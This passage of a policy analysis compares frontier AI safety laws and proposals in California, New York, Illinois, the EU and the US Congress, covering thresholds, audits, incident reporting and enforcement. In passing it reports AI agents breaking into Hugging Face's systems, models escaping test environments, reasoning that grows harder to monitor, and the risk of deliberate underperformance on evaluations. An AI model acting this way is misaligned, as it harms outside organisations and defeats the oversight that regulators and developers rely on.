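The state receives little beyond what the public sees. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic supported the bill.

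Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the Act defines these incidents narrowly, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI probably did not have to report under this Act when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, unless somebody was physically hurt or the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. This is a serious gap in a law meant mainly to gather evidence, because it can miss the kind of incidents that did most to change the debate in 2026.

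The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its framework or doesn't follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. However, it gives no official an express power to run a test, repeat one or demand the evidence behind a summary. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as empowering public bodies to verify what companies say. ARI, the advocacy group behind the September letter to the Senate, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to do this, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's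 suspicions. The text of the Act supports this objection, since it provides for little verification.

Changing the definitions takes another act of the Legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's author had described a version that let the Attorney General adjust its scope. The enacted text contains no such power.

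The computing threshold may need updating soon. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly used less computing power than the same threshold in SB 1047. OpenAI had found that giving a model more time to think about each question could improve its results, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power used for that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in its account of SB 53 that DeepSeek's latest models at the time also fell below the threshold, although CAISI's tests indicated they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

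### Where New York and Illinois go further

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The differences mostly give public bodies more information or more say.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
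|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

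New York's most important addition is the power to make rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the new office can issue regulations to implement the law, potentially including "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". Developers will fund the office through fees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it should have some money of its own.

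This wording seems to let New York decide what a disclosure must contain. The office could require every report to state how many attempts the model had at each test and what the developer compared it with. It would have more trouble justifying an order to run a particular test, because its power covers reporting and publication. But even control over content could matter well beyond New York, since a company is unlikely to write a vaguer safety report for everybody else.

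California has no equivalent. Its Office of Emergency Services may make regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, mentions a rulemaking power in New York but not in Illinois.

Illinois instead requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the significant step beyond California and New York. MultiState reports that New York's bill originally required an audit too, but lawmakers removed the requirement. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, and the report goes to the state agency and the Attorney General. An outsider will therefore see more than the published summaries.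 The state agency still has no say over the thresholds or tests, and Illinois does not license the auditors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. It proposes what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which Congress adopts the common core of the state laws and then preempts those laws. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, but the details of the blueprint give companies a larger role than that suggests.

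Under the blueprint, companies would evaluate their models for cyber risks, weapons, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI developing more capable AI). They would publish frameworks and reports and hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would also have to evaluate each model before release, using methods it had developed with the companies, so the government would help set part of the standard. The government could not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

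In its markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology observes that "severe risk" is undefined, although the evaluation and liability provisions both depend on the term. It also worries that state laws would be gone before the federal system was working. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its methods, and the country would need a supply of qualified auditors.

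Anthropic responded eight days later with its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of civil aircraft. The government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The comparison implies that a public agency would decide what counts as failing. The framework is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to OpenAI's blueprint on the power to stop a release.

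By October, Anthropic was circulating a quite different proposal to lawmakers. Politico published the leaked draft bill on October 16, and Hashim (2026) criticized it in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Third-party evaluators would assess models and company practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

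Hashim also thought the draft's provisions on security and containment failures were better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the preemption language and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Between June and October, the company went from asking for a government that can block models to asking for one that has to go to court. One likely reason is the forced withdrawal of its models, which came two days after it published the framework. Hashim thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious administration targeted it. Wanting that protection is reasonable, but published criteria and a right of appeal would have provided it without barring the department from setting any standard. With state laws preempted as well, Congress would have to pass a new law each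 time the standard needed to be stricter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made a real concession by accepting compulsory outside assessment. But OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft bill would each leave officials with little or no power to act on results they disliked.

### A framework that promises very little

The main objection to all of these schemes is that a company can meet its own standard by setting it low. Suppose there are two developers in Illinois in 2028. One has promised to run a controlled trial with novices before every major release, and to delay the release if the trial shows that the model helps them a lot. The other has promised to "consider relevant evidence of biological risk". The first skips a trial because its competitor is about to launch, and the auditor reports a violation. The second briefly checks a benchmark score, and the auditor reports no violation, even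 though its model could be the more dangerous of the two.

The law would then punish the company that promised more, and its lawyers would advise it to promise less next time. Meta could follow its all-steps rule and still release a model that OpenAI or Anthropic would have restricted. ARI says developers have backslid on safety over the past year. It concludes that their expertise should inform federal rules, but that companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

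Redactions and omissions make the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether the company followed its framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

Defenders of the approach point out that a company has to promise something, since its framework must cover all ten subjects and be published. Researchers, customers and journalists can then compare it with what competitors have promised. If the company weakens a commitment, it has to give its reasons within 30 days, and it can't mislead people about whether it is keeping its remaining commitments. Most importantly, Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step. If the published frameworks show that four developers do something sensible and a fifth doesn't, the Legislature has a candidate for a binding rule and evidence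 that companies can comply with it.

This works only if people can recognize weak promises. A promise like "We consider relevant evidence" is easy to recognize as weak. Two long frameworks are harder to judge when they use different attackers, baselines and thresholds, and the state laws don't require developers to use the same ones. Public pressure is also unlikely to do much about a risk that customers never see. For example, a company choosing a coding assistant has little reason to care whether the developer ran a good trial with biology novices.

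California has now provided an early test of the claim that disclosure leads to better rules. On November 18, eight days after the Carnegie report, the state published recommendations that depart from SB 53's central choice. Under the recommendations, summarized in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testing would be compulsory through training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom accused President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The same complaint applies to the thresholds in SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

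The proposal for firmer standards came a little under 14 months after the flexible law, which is roughly the sequence Singer and colleagues have in mind. But the announcement doesn't attribute the proposal to anything developers disclosed under SB 53. It cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and growing concern about companies using AI to build AI. It therefore supports the idea that legislators learn as they go much more than the idea that they learn from the required disclosures. The recommendations also aren't law yet. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and that a faster route needs something like a two-thirds vote or emergency powers.

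### How detailed a framework has to be

California could answer much of the objection without writing any tests. It could require each developer to state in its framework, for every risk in the statute, what kind of attacker it has in mind, what it compares the model with, which result would make it act, and how. The developer would still choose all of these, but an auditor would have specific commitments to check, and outsiders could see which developers had promised least.

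A developer could still set a threshold far too high, so someone would also have to judge whether its choices were good enough. Bank supervisors make a similar judgment when they decide whether a bank may use its own risk model. Under the draft federal bill that the Future of Privacy Forum analyzed, licensed assessors would judge both whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate.

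Singer and colleagues say that California has to decide at the start of implementation how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

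California's SB 53 doesn't give any agency a clear power to decide how detailed a framework must be. New York's office may be able to ask for more detail through its reporting rules, but in California the main legal basis for requiring it is that a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish a "compliant" document. Until the Legislature amends the Act, much depends on how the Attorney General interprets "compliant" and whether that office is willing to sue over a framework that covers all ten subjects but commits the company to almost nothing.

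## The European approach: a negotiated code under the AI Office

Unlike California, the European Union has a specialized regulator, the AI Office, and a long text setting out what a safety framework should contain. Independent experts, not the AI Office, drafted the text over nine months, while hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society groups commented.

### Law, code and Commission

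The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 51 to 56 contain the main rules for these models but leave most of the detail about testing to others.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products other companies build on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess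 and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A Code of Practice supplies the detail. The AI Office chose its drafters for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the three chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter: computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and AI researcher Matthias Samwald.

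Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can follow it or show in another appropriate way that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both companies still have to meet the Act's duties.

The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate. If it isn't, the Commission can write common rules that bind every developer, without needing a new law from Parliament. This gave companies a reason to negotiate seriously, because they would have had less say in those rules. The Commission accepted the code in August 2025. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until Europe's standards bodies publish a formal standard, which could still prescribe a test.

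The European approach is close to the flexible standard with strong oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommended, but it adds a code that is much more specific than the statute and easier to revise.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The full text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that sign must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to design or obtain.
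- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Manipulation isn't in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The code's entry on cyberattacks is also wider than California's, because it covers models that significantly lower the barriers for human attackers, even if people direct every step.

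Developers must also look for further systemic risks. They first list candidates, drawing on examples such as major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. They then analyze the nature and sources of each and decide which are systemic.

For example, emotional dependence on chatbots belongs on the list of candidate risks as a threat to public mental health. A large number of users would count toward treating it as systemic, but a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If people become just as attached to older and weaker models, the developer could drop this risk at the third step and would have no duty under the code to analyze it further. The developer makes the first decision, but it must describe its search for risks to the AI Office, so officials could object.

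Officials can propose candidate risks without redrafting the code. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act, when they compile the list. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. If the panel published a warning about one of these, signatories would have to consider it, but they could still conclude that the risk wasn't systemic.

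### How six risks became four

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six compulsory risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list was down to four. Automated research had become part of loss of control, and discrimination had moved to a longer list of risks for developers to consider.

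Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament wanted discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights back on the compulsory list. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote that month to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. They objected that assessing these risks was becoming voluntary, and that a code shouldn't narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. They had a good argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. Recital 110, which the code cites as a basis for its four risks, also includes harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers that international approaches have identified.

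The case for a short list relies on a different part of the same definition, which requires a risk to be specific to frontier capabilities. A small, old model can discriminate when it screens job applications, so discrimination doesn't obviously qualify. A longer list also means more work, because each risk needs scenarios, tests, acceptance criteria and a justification. Industry groups complained throughout the drafting that the drafts went beyond the Act. In the statement they published with the final code in July 2025, the chairs also urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

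It's hard to tell how much company lobbying contributed to the change. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. But the chairs' reading of the definition is defensible on its merits, and automated AI research, which matters a great deal to the leading developers, stayed in.

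The final text is firmer than the lawmakers had feared, since developers must carry out the wider search. But developers can still decide that discrimination is outside the scope of their assessments, which they can't do for the four named risks, such as cyber offence.

### Rules for testing without a named test

The code requires developers to evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people. The code names no particular benchmark and sets no pass mark.

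The code regulates the quality of evaluations. Results must be accurate within the test and a fair guide to how the model would behave outside it, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. Evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Evaluators need relevant expertise, good access to the model and enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

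The rules on elicitation are the most useful part of the code. Developers must at least match the skill of the attackers in their own threat scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain a model to remove its refusals, the developer must test a version with the refusals removed. Developers must also give the model the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use, and minimize the chance that it deliberately underperforms. These rules address developers that test half-heartedly to get a low score. However, the developer writes the scenario, so it can make the test easier by assuming a less capable attacker.

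These rules wouldn't settle whether developers should measure biological risk with a laboratory trial or a computer study. A developer that chose the computer study would have to explain how well the results carry over to real laboratory work, and one that chose the trial would have to explain why so few successes were enough to reach a conclusion. Requiring these explanations is better than accepting either method without one. The drafters probably didn't expect a new trial for every release, since the novices in the study by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks, longer than the suggested 20 business days.

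The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice, described as whatever the developers of these models accept as the best available methods. The standard therefore rises when outside researchers invent a better test, and nobody has to amend the code when an old test no longer suits newer models. But the baseline partly depends on what developers already do, so if none of them runs long trials, an official who wants one has to argue from the research literature.

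The code also limits how much risk can build up when developers compare each model to the latest rival. A developer can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The developer must test both models on relevant benchmarks, and the new one can't score more than trivially higher. The reference model must either predate the code or have gone through the full assessment, so a company can't excuse a long run of small increases in risk by pointing each time to its previous model.

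Critics disagree about who gains from the flexible wording. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in one version of the safety section, and objected that this gives too much power to the officials who will interpret it. The opposite worry is that developers will interpret it first, leaving officials to notice and disagree. Both can be true, because a developer decides what is appropriate before release and the AI Office may overrule it months later.

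The Commission has started to narrow some of these terms through guidance. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report with a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for managing risk. Similar guidance on thresholds or tests of biological risk would do much more to make developers' results comparable.

### What a signatory still decides

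METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the code leaves developers to fill in. METR wrote it for a hypothetical company, drawing mainly on the code. The company adopts the code's four risks almost word for word and always assesses them. But METR had to define the levels of risk, which the code calls tiers, itself. METR notes in the draft that the code doesn't prescribe the tiers or their safeguards, and that the safeguards in the example may not be sufficient.

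In the example, a model reaches a tier for cyber offence if it can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost. METR sets the measurable threshold at solving, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, it must set up identity checks for customers who want to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

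Another signatory could adopt the same four risks as METR's imaginary company but choose challenges that take 40 hours, or require the model to succeed nine times out of ten. It could then release a model without identity checks, even though METR's imaginary company would restrict that model.

The code limits how developers can set their risk tiers. For the four named risks, tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's current level. The developer has to justify its tiers, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. A promise to "consider relevant evidence of biological risk" would not meet these requirements, but an unreasonably high threshold might if the developer argued for it well.

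Because the code requires a tier that the model has not reached, a developer whose model passes the top tier has to add a higher one. The scale can therefore keep growing as models improve. Reaching a new tier doesn't automatically stop a release, because the developer can proceed if it concludes that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so the regime relied on cooperation for its first year. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

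The Commission now has three main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), and require corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market (Article 93). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

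A regulation that came into force on August 10 sets out what an evaluation can involve. The text, in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access at least as extensive as the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company can't train its next model to pass the test. When it appoints outside experts, it must look at any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. In an emergency, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

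SB 53 gives California's officials nothing comparable. The procedure is also far more open than the American federal reviews. A developer facing a fine gets the preliminary findings, at least 21 days to answer them, and access to the Commission's file. But neither the regulation nor the code specifies what test result would lead the Commission to act.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler describes supervision before then as very cooperative. The AI Office asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the code's chairs had asked for a year earlier.

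Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Not every developer got a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. A company that doesn't answer can get a second request and then a fine. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright.

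The AI Office next sent formal requests about the summer's break-ins, having found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission made further requests in November for the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made to its risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

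Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both companies were testing when their models broke into other organizations' systems, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents. Stanciuc says the Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support that argument because they start a model's life cycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run and require risk assessment throughout. But guidelines and a voluntary code can't extend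 a statute, so a court may have to decide. If the exemption applies, developers will set their own rules for pre-market research and testing, when the most serious known incidents took place.

Incident reporting has worked better. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 probably didn't require it to report.

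Capacity is a bigger problem than legal power. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In June 2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. So far, none of the reported questions to developers has been about why a threshold is set where it is.

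### A public list of judgment calls

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that more access to the companies won't be enough. The code sets the stages at which developers must disclose information, but in her view it lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Many of these decisions involve judgments about what "safe" means or how much testing is enough. Companies can present these judgments as technical methods, which makes them hard for outsiders to dispute.

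Martino Lena gives three examples of companies making value judgments that nothing obliged them to present as such. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in a capability test of GPT-6 Astra, which is a choice about which kind of error is worse. It also released Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment instead. Anthropic withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators inside the company. She thinks all three decisions may be defensible.

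She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such judgments, from risk identification to monitoring after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it, but they could still decide as they liked. The next revision of the code would introduce the system, and a first version could draw on documents already public.

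One entry might be the comparison a developer uses when it measures how much its model helps with biological weapons. One company would enter "the internet alone", another "the best rival model" and a third "no comparison". An official could see at once that their results don't measure the same thing, and could ask the third company why it made no comparison. Today the official would have to look for this in three long reports that each describe it differently, if at all.

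The gap is somewhat smaller than Martino Lena suggests. The code already requires developers to explain in confidential reports how they scored their evaluations and how they decided to go ahead with a model. It also gives reasoning that is less legible to humans as an example of what they should report to the AI Office. So the Office should be able to learn about the first two of her examples without a taxonomy. But it lacks a common structure that separates judgments from methods and makes different companies' choices easy to compare. The public gets much less information, because developers must publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A public taxonomy wouldn't change this unless the developers' entries were public too.

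The proposal deliberately does not specify which choices are acceptable. A company could state that it will release models until they match a professional hacker over a 40-hour task, and it would comply fully with the taxonomy. Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target while the technology moves so quickly. But the AI Office will eventually have to tell a developer that its threshold is too high. A record of other developers' thresholds would help the Office defend that decision, but if those were all too high as well, the record would make the mistake look normal.

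The taxonomy would also depend on developers' honesty. A company could describe a commercial decision as a principled one, and the AI Office would need internal documents or staff on site to tell the difference. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would help. A first version built from public documents would mostly contain the kinds of decisions that companies have already chosen to disclose. To find other kinds, the AI Office would have to use its powers to demand documents and add what it learned. If the taxonomy were only in the code, Meta and any other company that hadn't signed could ignore it.

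## The case for licensed independent assessors

Under both SB 53 and the EU's code, developers choose their own thresholds. Officials who object are short of legal power in California and of staff in Brussels. Governments could instead give the technical work to private bodies that need a license to do it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the general case for this, which they first put forward in 2019. (Clark works at Anthropic, so the idea comes partly from a company that would be one of the customers.)

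Proponents of licensed independent assessors think current approaches have two weaknesses. Legislatures and agencies can't translate public aims into technical requirements quickly enough, so most of them have turned to standards bodies outside government. But many of the decisions those bodies make are about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster innovation, and voters have no control over those bodies.

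In a regulatory market, the government decides only what outcome it wants, which could be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions get through, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators get a license by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and companies must hire a licensed regulator. These regulators write the detailed rules, check compliance and penalize violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to push the regulators to invent better tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically, and they doubt that the public sector would build such tools.

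Private regulators of fraud are easy to compare because fraud is common. After a year, a government could count the bad transactions each regulator missed. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless assessor of frontier models could keep a clean record for as long as a careful one. The government would have to judge assessors by their methods instead of their results, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work everywhere, and frontier AI looks like one of the harder places to try them.

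Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to apply. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

Ball's version needs less coercion, but its effect depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts rarely hold them responsible for what customers do, the legal protection is worth little and few will apply. If courts often do, developers will want the certificate badly and will look for the body that grants it most easily. An assessor can test only for the kinds of misuse it has thought of, but the protection would presumably also cover kinds that nobody thought of.

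### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a mandatory version in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. OpenAI backed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, including the thresholds for casualties and damage, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone make. Its definition would therefore cover a gang that used a model to build a cyber weapon even if people directed every step, a case SB 53 seems to miss.

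The definition also creates a new problem because it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a rival's chatbot is publicly available, so a model that gives the same help adds no catastrophic risk. The exclusion that the bill shares with SB 53 weakens that argument, since it doesn't count other foundation models as public sources. If the argument succeeded anyway, developers would have legal support for comparing each release with the latest rival model.

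A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would review them every year. The requirements would have to cover nine subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, model weight security, and decisions about release and internal use. No California agency clearly has the power to set such requirements. The Under Secretary could require every developer to state which attacker it assumes, what it compares its model with, and which result would make it act.

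It's less clear that the Under Secretary could set the thresholds. The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, so a small, capable model like o1-mini would stay outside the law.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would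 need only an auditor, even if it had the most capable model.

To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would get developers to fix problems. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its license if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer hadn't carried out.

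The assessor proposes the tests and the government approves them. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill because it doesn't "freeze a single testing method into statute". This is an advantage over a fixed pass mark on the Virology Capabilities Test, because an assessor could stop relying on the test as soon as it became too easy for models, without Congress having to act.

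### How much the bill's test leaves to the assessor

An IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and worries about one disaster, a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion. On a simple expected-value reading, the model passes only if the chance of that disaster is below 1%. An assessor who puts the chance at 0.3% would approve the model, and one who puts it at 3% would not. Current evidence can't settle a disagreement of that size. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the confidence interval for the models' effect on novices was about eleven times the lower end, and assessors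 would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

The benefits are no easier to determine, because the bill doesn't specify whether a benefit counts if users could get it from a rival's model. If such benefits count, every slightly improved chatbot gets credit for nearly everything chatbots do. If only new benefits count, most releases add little, and a small risk would be enough to fail them. An assessor could decide almost any close case by choosing between these two methods.

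The test also doesn't require cheap precautions. With a 0.5% chance of the pandemic, the same model has an expected harm of $25 billion, so it passes. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $12.5 billion in expected harm, but the model passes without it. An ordinary duty of reasonable care would probably require that safeguard.

Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make the choices about values and private regulators to work out the technical methods. This bill states the outcome so broadly that a private firm would decide how much risk of mass death is worth accepting for a given economic gain. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use them to limit the firm's discretion by setting a value for a life saved, specifying which benefits count, and capping the probability of the worst disasters regardless of benefits.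 But the bill doesn't require any of this, and an Under Secretary who wanted to avoid the argument could leave these choices to the assessors.

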